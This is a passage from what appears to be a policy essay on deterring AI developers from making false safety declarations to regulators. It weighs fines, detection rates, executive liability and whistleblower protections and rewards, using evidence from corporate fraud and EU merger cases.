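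The European fine is capped at 3 percent of revenue in the previous financial year, so a fast-growing developer risks a much smaller fine if the Commission decides quickly. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2026, the cap would be about $138 million, less than the company now earns in a day. If it waited until 2027, the cap would be at least $1 billion, based on revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone.

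The assumed gain of $2 billion is large but possible. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* puts Anthropic's operating income for the June quarter at $1 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports operating losses in the following quarter of $567 million for Anthropic and $10.9 billion for OpenAI. Neither company had $2 billion of profit to lose in two months, but a delay could still leave a company $2 billion worse off if sales fell while costs stayed the same. For Anthropic, that would mean losing about 18 percent of two months' revenue, which is plausible if the delayed model is a flagship but unlikely if it is a minor update.

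### The argument that no fine can work

Critics of fines can make a more general argument that doesn't depend on the $2 billion figure. The company that first builds the most capable AI may gain trillions of dollars. Legislators cap fines at sums that such a company would hardly notice, and regulators probably won't discover a false declaration. If they do, the company will pay years later, after it has won the race. Raising the fine enough to make up for the low odds of detection and the delay would not help, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A rational company would therefore lie whenever the truth would slow it down.

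Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) accept part of this argument in *Catastrophic Liability*, writing that competition gives AI companies an incentive to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety practices. But each step of the argument needs separate testing.

A false declaration could be worth billions of dollars to an AI developer. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic has been seeking about $1.4 trillion in its stock-market listing, according to The Straits Times. The value of a lie depends on how much it raises a company's chance of winning the AI race. If the winner gets $1 trillion, a lie that raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth $2 billion, and one that raises it by 5 points is worth $50 billion. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the sanction would have to be $500 billion to offset the $50 billion gain.

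The argument is therefore strong only if a short delay can decide which company wins. So far, the market has not looked that way. Gulf News reports that OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026 and then regained momentum, while Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent. A company that can recover from a weak period can probably recover from a two-month delay. But if AI systems begin to build their own successors, a small lead might grow quickly. An executive who expects this, rightly or wrongly, will put a very high value on avoiding a two-month delay.

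Telling the truth also often costs little. In the invented case, an honest compute total would have brought new reporting duties in California but no ban on release. If the extra staff and embarrassment would have cost $10 million, and the chance of detection was 10 percent, a $100 million sanction would be enough to offset the savings from lying. The daily penalty and the turnover-based fine both exceed that amount after a year, but a single $1 million penalty would still be too small.

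Kierans and colleagues argue that documenting safety work reduces the liability of responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security, based partly on interviews with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that good records of governance could reduce legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. If AI developers benefited in the same way, some false declarations would bring no gain. But after California's suit against OpenAI, a developer may not see honest records as protection.

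Developers have more to lose by telling the truth when a regulator can act on the answer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes halting development or deployment while a dispute over a safeguard is unresolved. This would make declarations far more useful, but a developer that admitted to a weak safeguard could lose months. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure alone. A halt would still harm the developer, even if it were not legally a penalty. Legislators who give regulators the power to stop a model should therefore raise the sanction for lying at the same time.

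Current laws cap fines, but legislators can change the caps. They could, for example, let a court impose a fine of ten times the gain. The court would then have to estimate how much less the company would have earned if it had been delayed. A percentage of revenue is easier to calculate but has little connection to how much the company gained from the false declaration.

Nobody has measured how often AI developers' false declarations come to light, so the 10 percent in the example is a guess. The chance of detection also grows each time the company has to repeat the lie. Stigler gives the probability of at least one detection in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of detecting each offence. If each quarterly report carries a separate 10 percent chance, the total is 34 percent after one year and 57 percent after two. The sanction needed to deter a lie that gains the company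 $2 billion then falls from $20 billion to about $5.8 billion after one year and $3.5 billion after two.

This calculation is probably too optimistic, because the chances are not independent. An agency that accepted the first false total without seeing the logs will probably accept the next one for the same reason. Repetition helps more if each report gives a different employee or auditor an opportunity to notice the error.

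**The company pays the fine after the race is over.** Delay makes a fine less costly to a company that can invest the money in the meantime. If the company expects to earn 20 percent a year and the case takes four years, the $20 billion sanction must rise to about $41 billion to have the same effect. Legislators could offset the delay by requiring interest from the date of the false declaration.

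Adding interest to a fine does not help if executives believe that winning the AI race will make their company too powerful to punish, or that money will matter much less by then. Only a sanction imposed before the race is decided would have much effect on them. Polinsky and Shavell mention that businesses can lose the right to operate in certain markets, which prevents further harm even if the threat did not deter the company. But the authorities would still have to discover the lie in time.

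**A company cannot pay more than it owns.** Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Financial Express, so it could have paid a $20 billion fine. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge caused by the rise in the company's own valuation, according to Financial Express. The loss would therefore be a poor reason for not paying a fine. However, if a false declaration were worth more than about $13 billion and had a 10 percent chance of being detected, the fine needed to outweigh the gain would exceed all of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments.

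A developer with less money would reach that limit sooner. In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, Polinsky and Shavell (1991) found that when offenders differ in wealth, the best fine is generally less than the richest could pay. A fine based on turnover adjusts to the size of the company, but it would be small for a start-up with little revenue and billions of investors' money.

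The limit on what a company can pay is a much greater problem for disasters than for false declarations. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, but the damage could be greater. Suppose a false declaration creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage. No developer could pay that sum after a disaster. But the expected harm is $1 billion, so even with a 10 percent chance of detection, a $10 billion fine for the declaration itself would be enough to match it. Polinsky and Shavell give this difference as a reason to penalise dangerous acts instead of waiting for the harm.

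### What else a developer could lose

The total sanction also includes the loss of customers, investors and government permission. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the company warns that large customers could reduce or stop their spending. At the third-quarter rate, losing all five for a year would cut revenue by about $17 billion. Computing costs were about 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. If the company avoided computing costs equal to that share of the lost revenue, it would be about $7.7 billion worse off. That loss and a $1.2 billion fine would together deter the lie worth $2 billion if the chance of detection was at least about 23 percent.

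Customers buy a model because it works, and many might not care that its developer misled a regulator, so the developer might lose few sales. Shareholders could lose more. A 1.3 percent fall in the value of a company worth $1.4 trillion would cost them more than $18 billion. Adding that loss to the fine and the lost sales would count some costs twice, because a share price already reflects what investors expect both to cost. Reputational losses after past scandals have varied widely depending on who was deceived.

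Government permission may matter more than either. ARI says the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If officials can already hold up a model, they could take much longer to scrutinise a company they had caught lying. The company would then lose time, which is also what it had gained by lying.

A penalty measured in time would have an advantage over a fine because its length would not depend on how much a month's lead is worth. If a lie saves two months and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty must delay the company by 20 months to offset the expected gain, whether a month is worth $1 billion or $100 billion. But a 20-month suspension might destroy a developer, and it would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. If the criteria for suspension were unspecified, an administration could use the same power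 to punish a company for political reasons.

### The executive's calculation

A company's interests can differ from those of the people who prepare its declarations. Suppose an executive owns a share s of the company and would receive a further personal benefit b from the lie, such as a bonus. Let q be the chance that a court punishes her personally, and L the cost of that punishment to her, including prison, her lost career and any fine that the company cannot reimburse. She has a financial reason to lie when

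s × [g − p × (F + R)] + b > q × L

In the example, with a $1.2 billion fine and no other losses, the company expects to gain $1.88 billion from the lie. A founder who owns 1 percent would gain $18.8 million. If her chance of conviction is 2 percent, because prosecutors have to prove what she knew, the punishment must be at least as bad for her as losing $940 million to deter her. The maximum fine for a false Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, $5 million, is far too small. A long prison sentence might be enough, since a billionaire might give up most of her fortune to avoid it.

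A manager who owns 0.001 percent of the company and expects a $200,000 bonus if the model is released on time would gain about $219,000 in total. If she has a 10 percent chance of conviction because she wrote the incriminating messages, a punishment that costs her $2.2 million is enough to deter her. A few years in prison and the end of her career could easily cost her that much. Personal liability can therefore deter a manager even when the fine does not deter the company. If the company cannot make the false declaration without her, her refusal may prevent it.

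The company could respond by paying the manager more. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company and its employee can shift a financial penalty between them by contract, so it may not matter which of them the law fines. With $1.88 billion to gain, the company could also afford to offer her a very large bonus for risking prison. But such a payment would be hard to explain to an investigator, and the manager could report the offer.

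Personal liability is also useful when a company wants its employees to be honest. A manager might hide a bad test result to meet a deadline, even though the company would lose far more than she gained if the lie came out. The company can dismiss her or take back her bonus, but the damage she could cause may far exceed what she owns. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the threat of prison can then be worthwhile, even if the company can afford the ideal fine.

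Doubling the length of a prison sentence does not double its deterrent effect. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the first years in prison may be the worst, partly because of the stigma, and that people give less weight to years further in the future. A 10 percent chance of two years in prison would deter an executive who thinks this way more than a 1 percent chance of twenty, although the expected time is the same.

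An executive may also fear losing her job, but this depends on who controls the company. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors could not easily outvote them. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will generally be able to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A chief executive who lied would therefore have more to fear from the trustees than from shareholders.

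### Why penalties should rise with the lie

Threatening every false declaration with the largest possible sanction would remove the extra discouragement from committing a worse offence, which economists call marginal deterrence. Stigler gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. Similarly, a developer that has already understated its compute total would have no further reason to be honest about an alarming test.

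A graduated scale would keep the expected penalty at least as high as the gain at each step. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the total sanction would have to be at least ten times the gain, or $100 million for a lie worth $10 million, $2 billion for one worth $200 million, and $20 billion for one worth $2 billion. Courts could not measure the gains this precisely, but legislators could define the steps by what the lie concealed. A false registration detail would be at the bottom, and a hidden test result that would have stopped a release would be at the top.

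The current ceilings leave little room to scale penalties to the seriousness of the lie. If the only sanction is a $1 million penalty and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $100,000, which is too low to deter any lie worth more than that. Reducing the penalty for minor lies would separate them from serious ones, but would also make them more attractive. Polinsky and Shavell recognise this conflict between deterring the worst offences and deterring offences in general.

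Enforcers can also create marginal deterrence by making detection more likely for worse offences. Police, for example, can devote more effort to catching kidnappers who kill their victims. A regulator with a low maximum fine could likewise spend most of its time checking the declarations that determine whether a developer can release a model.

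## What past penalties did to corporate misreporting

The deterrence formula predicts that a company will report honestly if the sanction, or the chance of paying it, is high enough. Nobody has tested this on AI developers because their legal duties to report are too new. Researchers have instead studied polluting factories and companies that falsified their accounts. A few European merger cases also show what companies do when a declaration could affect a deal worth billions.

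### Punishment alone and punishment with inspections

In the meta-analysis *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues statistically pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of efforts to deter corporate crime. They sorted the estimates into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The researchers recommend regular inspections with some advice or education for the industry, but expect a mixture of measures to have the largest effect.

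The review doesn't prove that punishment alone is useless. Its 80 estimates average ten for each pairing of the four groups of measures with the two kinds of offender, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. The studies also cover offences as different as pollution and accounting fraud, and Schell-Busey and colleagues ask for clearer definitions of corporate crime. In a published comment, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) praises the team's diligence but notes that the studies behind most of the tests have limits. He is not neutral, since the review cites his theory of responsive regulation in support of mixing measures.

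The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades systematic reviews, has low confidence in the article by Schell-Busey and colleagues. It has high confidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a longer review that the same four researchers and two others published two years earlier. The grades concern how the teams carried out and documented their reviews, and the 2014 review, at 105 pages, had more room for documentation than a journal article.

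Data on pollution are better than data on most corporate crime because factories have to report their own discharges regularly. A 2005 study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, estimated that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the mill that had, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

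This seems to contradict the meta-analysis, but the mills were already filing reports and being inspected, so each fine was in practice combined with other measures. A larger problem for the study of false declarations is that the data on violations came from the mills' own reports. After a neighbouring mill was fined, a manager could reduce recorded violations either by cleaning the water or by falsifying the figures. Most managers probably cleaned the water, since deliberate misreporting was a crime and inspectors sometimes took their own samples. But the study measured reported compliance, so it could not directly measure whether the reports were honest.

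Inspections without penalties may also achieve little. In a study published in 2018, Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to increase inspections at randomly chosen plants. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to impose a costly penalty on them or to find the extreme polluters, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than most of the studies in the meta-analysis offer. It suggests that an AI regulator that had the right to inspect but was unwilling to penalise the violations it found would change little.

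### How much fraud nobody finds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated what share of fraud stays hidden, which studies of known offences cannot measure. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001, and all of them had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) had good reason to search the old accounts for fraud. Companies with other auditors attracted less suspicion.

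Let F mean that a company committed fraud. The share of companies that commit fraud and get caught is

Pr(F) × Pr(caught | F)

where Pr(caught | F) is the detection rate. Researchers can observe the product but neither of its parts. To separate them, Dyck and colleagues assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies and that the later scrutiny exposed every one of those frauds. Pr(F) is then the same in both groups and cancels out:

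normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, if 3 percent of former Andersen clients and 1 percent of other companies were found to have committed fraud, the normal detection rate would be one in three. The study counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the companies could not have been reacting to the extra scrutiny.

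| Type of misconduct | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 29% |
| Accounting restatements, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 47% |
| Misconduct in the SEC's accounting enforcement releases | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the two lowest figures most, because new auditors were well placed to find those kinds of misconduct. Their best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. They also estimate that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates of misreporting as high as 22 percent.

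The true detection rate is probably below one in three. If the scrutiny of Andersen's clients missed some frauds, or if Enron's failure also led to closer checks on other companies, the calculation overstates the normal detection rate. It would understate the rate if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, but the study compared them with other companies on eight measures and found no sign of this. Most of the "fraud" is alleged, because companies nearly always settle before a court rules on their intent. The sample includes only companies with more than $750 million in assets.

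A company can be found out and still escape punishment. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that began between 1978 and 2002. Companies restated their accounts 1,455 times in the same years, so there were about 40 actions for every 100 restatements. From 1998 to 2002, the years closest to the Andersen data, there were only about 22 for every 100.

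Multiplying these ratios by the 34 percent detection rate for restatements gives a chance of roughly 7 to 14 percent that a misstatement leads to enforcement. This estimate is crude because some restatements correct honest errors and some enforcement actions involve no restatement, but the range includes the 10 percent assumed earlier for the lie worth $2 billion. Only 231 of the 585 companies had to pay a fine or a civil settlement, which reduces the chance of a payment to about 3 to 5 percent.

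### What companies lose on the stock market

The legal penalties in those 585 cases averaged only $23.5 million per company. Karpoff and colleagues also measured how far each company's share price fell, relative to the market, on each day investors learned something about the misconduct or the case against the company, and added up the falls. For the 384 companies with enough data, the total averaged 38 percent of market value, or about $397 million.

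On average, 24.5 percent of that fall, or about $97 million, came from investors correcting their valuation of a company that had inflated its accounts. Expected legal penalties, including settlements with shareholders, explained another 8.8 percent, or about $35 million. The researchers attributed the remaining two-thirds, roughly $265 million, to lost reputation, by which they mean that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer the company worse terms in future. By this estimate, lost reputation cost more than seven times as much as the legal penalties.

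The researchers calculated the reputational loss as what remained after they subtracted the other losses, so it may include the cost of replacing managers or the effect of bad news about the business that came out on the same day. A few very large cases also dominate the averages; the median loss was only about $21 million. The study covers only companies that regulators caught, so an executive deciding whether to lie would have to multiply the loss by the small probability of being caught.

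The same three researchers also followed 2,206 people whom regulators had identified as responsible for misreporting. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs, but only 28 percent had faced criminal charges.

Companies lose much less reputation when they harm people they don't do business with. In 2005, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied listed companies that had broken environmental laws. The companies' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties and clean-up costs, which left almost no loss to attribute to reputation. A customer who buys chemicals from a polluting factory has no reason to fear that the chemicals are worse.

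In a 2017 British study, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found the same division within the financial industry. They measured how share prices responded when regulators announced a penalty. British regulators at the time usually kept an investigation secret until that announcement, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine together. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but negligible when it had harmed only third parties.

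A false compute figure in a confidential reply to a regulator resembles the environmental cases, because it does not harm the company's customers. A false claim that a model's safeguards keep business data secure is different, because customers rely on it. A company can also deceive both regulators and customers, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Legislators can make reputational losses more likely by requiring developers to publish a declaration, since a false public statement can also deceive customers and investors.

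### Facebook's answers about WhatsApp

European merger control is the closest existing match to a high-stakes AI declaration. A company that wants to buy another must describe both businesses to the European Commission, which can approve the deal, attach conditions or forbid it. Officials depend on the company for many of the facts, and their decision may be worth billions to it.

Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 after telling officials it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) says that the matching was already technically possible and that Facebook staff knew it. Facebook made the claim twice, on the deal's notification form and in a reply to a question, and the Commission treated these as separate infringements. It found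 the company "at least negligent", so it did not have to decide whether anyone had lied.

The Commission fined Facebook about $120 million, almost three years after the company first gave the false information. The fine was about 0.6 percent of the price of the WhatsApp deal, which Rappler gives as $19 billion. The Jordan Times' *EU fines Facebook 110m euros in WhatsApp case* describes it as the Commission's largest merger-related penalty up to then. The law allowed a fine of up to 1 percent of turnover, or about $276 million based on Facebook's 2016 revenue. The Commission set a lower amount partly because Facebook admitted the infringement and waived its right to a hearing.

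Facebook's gain from the false statement was less than the whole $19 billion, because the European Commission had also assessed the deal on the assumption that matching was possible and would have approved it anyway. In hindsight, Facebook may have gained no more than an easier review, but in 2014 it could not be sure of approval. Suppose the deal was worth $10 billion more to Facebook than it paid, and the statement raised the chance of approval by 2 percentage points. The expected value of the statement when Facebook made it was then $200 million, which is more than the fine even if detection had been certain.

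Facebook itself exposed the false information in August 2016, when its subsidiary WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to Facebook accounts. An AI developer that understated its training compute would have no similar reason to reveal the true figure.

In 2019 the Commission also fined General Electric €52 million over its purchase of a wind-turbine blade manufacturer. The company had said it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model, while it was offering customers a 12-megawatt one. Officials learned of the offer from a third party. This case is a better parallel to false declarations by AI developers than Facebook's, because the false statement concerned an unreleased product that outsiders could not examine. In 2021 the Commission fined the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for concealing a research project.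 Both companies gave their false information before the Commission fined Facebook in May 2017, so neither case can show whether that fine deterred anyone.

### Illumina's decision to close early

EU law also forbids companies to complete a merger while the Commission is examining it, and the maximum fine for doing so is much higher, at 10 percent of turnover. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, completed its purchase of the cancer-testing company Grail in August 2021, during the investigation. The price was $8 billion, according to Chemistry World's *EU and US competition authorities object to firms completing merger without approval*. In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina €432 million. This was the legal maximum, according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023), and more than three times the previous record of €124.5 million.

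Illumina announced the closing publicly and did not lie about it. The case is relevant because of how the company reportedly decided to close. According to the Commission, as quoted in pharmaphorum's *Illumina fined €432m for ignoring Grail merger objection*, Illumina "strategically weighed up" the risk of a fine against the risk of a large break-up fee if the deal failed. The Commission said Illumina also considered the profits it might make even if it later had to sell Grail. The law firm A&O Shearman puts the break-up fee at $300 million. An article on Mondaq notes that Illumina's proxy statement to shareholders suggests the same comparison. Crofts and McNelis (2023), in *Illumina fined EUR432 million euros in EU for ‘gun jumping’*, report that the company had expected a fine of this size.

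The deterrence formula explains why Illumina might have found the risk acceptable. If Illumina had been choosing only between a certain $300 million fee and a possible $476 million fine (the dollar figure in BioSpace's *EU Hits Illumina with Record $476M Fine for Unapproved Grail Deal*), closing early would have been cheaper on average whenever the chance of paying the fine was below 63 percent. Any profit from owning Grail would raise that break-even point.

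Illumina ultimately paid no fine. The Commission had taken the case at the request of France and five other countries, although the merger was too small to fall under EU rules automatically. In September 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the decisions accepting those requests, ruling that the Commission may not accept such a request from a national authority that could not examine the merger under its own law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024). Three days later, the Commission withdrew the fine and five other decisions because it had lacked jurisdiction from the start (European Commission, *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024). Illumina (2024) said this confirmed its longstanding view.

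The annulment weakens the case as an example of a company that knowingly broke the law and accepted the fine. Illumina had called the fines unlawful in 2023, and it was right. A company that doubts a regulator's jurisdiction can reasonably give less weight to a possible fine. No court tested the Commission's account of Illumina's motives, but the judgment concerned jurisdiction and did not contradict that account. The proxy statement is separate evidence that a large company with good lawyers compared the maximum fine with the cost of waiting and went ahead.

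Appeals also lower the expected penalty. In the formula, p has to include the chance that the fine survives in court, and Illumina's did not. Other measures had more practical effect. About ten weeks after the closing, the European Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate and fund it, and banned most exchanges of confidential information, which removed much of the benefit of closing early. American regulators also ordered Illumina to reverse the deal, and it spun Grail off in June 2024. Illumina later won in court, which cancelled the fine but did not restore its ownership of Grail.

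### The day-care experiment

Critics of small fines often cite *A Fine Is a Price*, a 2000 paper by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, but some came late and a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

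In the six centres, the number of late parents rose over the following weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. It stayed there after the centres abolished the fine in week 17. The other four centres had no similar increase.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and perhaps feared that the centre would exclude their child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was $3. The second is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, but treated the extra time as a service once they could pay for it.

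The explanation about information applies easily to companies. Before SB 53, lawyers for a developer considering publishing a false safety report could not say how a court might respond. Now they can cite a statutory maximum penalty of $1 million. The known maximum would matter less if executives also feared prosecution, or if the legislature had a record of raising penalties when companies treated them as fees.

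The explanation about guilt applies less well to companies, because a company has no feelings and its lawyers are paid to think about consequences. But the people who prepare its declarations can feel guilty about lying. An engineer who would otherwise refuse to falsify a safety report might find it easier to do so if her manager described the fine as a budget item. A statute can counter this by calling the false statement an offence as well as setting a fine for it.

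The experiment covered ten centres in one city, and the fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. A fine of 1,000 shekels would almost certainly have made parents arrive on time. Staff could also see every late parent, so the experiment doesn't show how fines affect conduct that is hard to detect. The result is a reason to worry about a $1 million ceiling for a company with billions in revenue, but not a reason to oppose a fine of several percent of turnover.

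### What applies to a few very rich AI developers

The detection estimates are probably an upper limit on how often regulators would catch false AI declarations. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and short sellers and shareholders' lawyers make money by finding errors in them. In more than half of the cases where Karpoff and colleagues could identify what first drew regulators' attention, it was the company's own disclosure of an accounting irregularity. False accounts also tend to be exposed because the company eventually runs out of cash. A confidential summary of internal risk gets no such scrutiny, so a regulator would probably discover no more than one false summary in three.

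The large reputational losses do not apply to a lie told only to a regulator, so it would be wrong to add $7 million to a $1 million penalty for the developer's likely loss of reputation. Investors may be an exception, because AI developers need a great deal of outside money, and a lender who learned that a company had deceived its regulator might also doubt its accounts.

Combining inspections with penalties should have the same advantage for routine duties such as quarterly risk summaries, which resemble the mills' pollution reports. Developers would repeatedly choose whether to report honestly, with modest gains from each lie. With so few companies, all their lawyers would hear about the first fine, and the evidence from the mills suggests that a fine on another company can deter almost as well as a fine on one's own. None of this evidence covers a declaration that an executive believes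 will decide who wins the AI race. There are also too few developers to ever produce the kind of statistics available on factories.

The merger cases are more informative about that decisive declaration than the averages are, although there are only a few. The companies were rich and well advised, and each had a great deal to gain from one approval. One important difference is that the Commission could forbid their deals, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services cannot stop an AI developer's release. A developer also could not use Illumina's best argument, because the EU AI Act plainly gives the Commission power over providers of general-purpose models. But the fine that failed to deter Illumina was 10 percent of turnover, whereas the maximum for a false answer about a frontier model is 3 percent.

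## Detection, candour and sanctions other than fines

A regulator can discourage lying by raising the fine or by catching more liars. If the chance of punishment rose from 10 to 50 percent, the sanction needed to deter the lie that gains a developer $2 billion would fall from $20 billion to $4 billion. A regulator is unlikely to reach 50 percent by reading developers' reports more closely, because the proof is inside the company. It needs insiders who will report false declarations, or auditors with access to the company.

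### Employees who know

Suppose 20 people at the invented developer know that the declared compute total leaves out the second training stage. If each has a 2 percent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one will is about 33 percent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to about 64 percent. The true figures would be lower, because colleagues influence one another and many will assume that someone else has spoken, but a small change in each person's willingness to report can still matter more than a large change in the fine.

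California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. The engineer who added up the operations would probably not qualify, but she could rely on California's general labour law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency.

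The 2026 amendments removed whistleblower protection from New York's RAISE Act. The state's general labour law still protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who report a suspected violation or a substantial danger to public safety. But it normally expects them to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, which gives a dishonest developer time to alter its records. Illinois kept specific protections, which Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes as a ban on retaliation against covered employees who report violations or serious public-safety risks, and a duty on large developers to set up anonymous internal channels.

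No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it without a recorded vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover current staff, former employees and contractors. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court for reinstatement, double back pay and damages, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains. An employment contract could not waive these rights. Severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI employees from approaching the government, according to Sen. Chris Coons's office (2025). In 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit agreements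 under which departing staff could have lost vested shares for criticising the company.

The federal bill leaves a gap for false declarations made to state agencies. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports of two kinds of "AI violation": a breach of federal law connected with AI, and a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. A lie to a federal agency breaches federal law, but a false risk summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services breaches only state law. An employee who reported the false summary would therefore have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a danger. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, would delete the phrase about responding, because an employer could always argue that it had responded appropriately. It would also extend the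 bill to violations of state law. These two short changes would close most of the gap.

The FRONTIER bill does not protect whistleblowers. Its predecessor, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections in a subtitle, but the sponsors left them out of the later bill. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. An employee could use that channel, but the Under Secretary is required to review only developers' reports and may ignore those from the public. If an employer identified and dismissed the employee, the bill would give her no remedy.

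Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring (2026) warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

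### Rewards for information

Protection from dismissal at best leaves a whistleblower where she started, and often leaves her worse off, since other employers may avoid her. The SEC therefore gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

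Rewards for whistleblowers seem to work, although the evidence comes from accounting and health care. In health care, whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. A 2010 study of large American corporate frauds by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of the cases there, compared with 14 percent in industries where such claims are rarely available. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that the SEC's reward scheme reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at the companies it newly exposed to the risk of whistleblowing. Rewards also attract unhelpful tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI regulator would receive far fewer, but it would need staff who could tell an informed complaint from a grudge.

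Neither the AI laws nor the federal whistleblower bill offers a reward. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. That act applies only to false claims for government money, so it might cover a developer that lied about its safeguards to win a federal contract, but it would not cover a false compute total. Once OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect their staff. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that act can apply when a disclosure concerns securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

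A reward set as a percentage of the fine is small when the fine is small. Thirty percent of California's $1 million ceiling is $300,000, which would hardly tempt an engineer who holds several million dollars of unvested shares, and under the SEC's rules a $1 million penalty would be just too small to earn any reward. Under the FRONTIER bill, the maximum fine of $734 million for the false compute total would support a reward of between $73 million and $220 million. Low ceilings therefore weaken deterrence both by limiting the fine and by making detection less likely. A state that did not want to raise its ceiling could pay fixed rewards out of developers' registration fees.

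### Who chooses and pays the auditor

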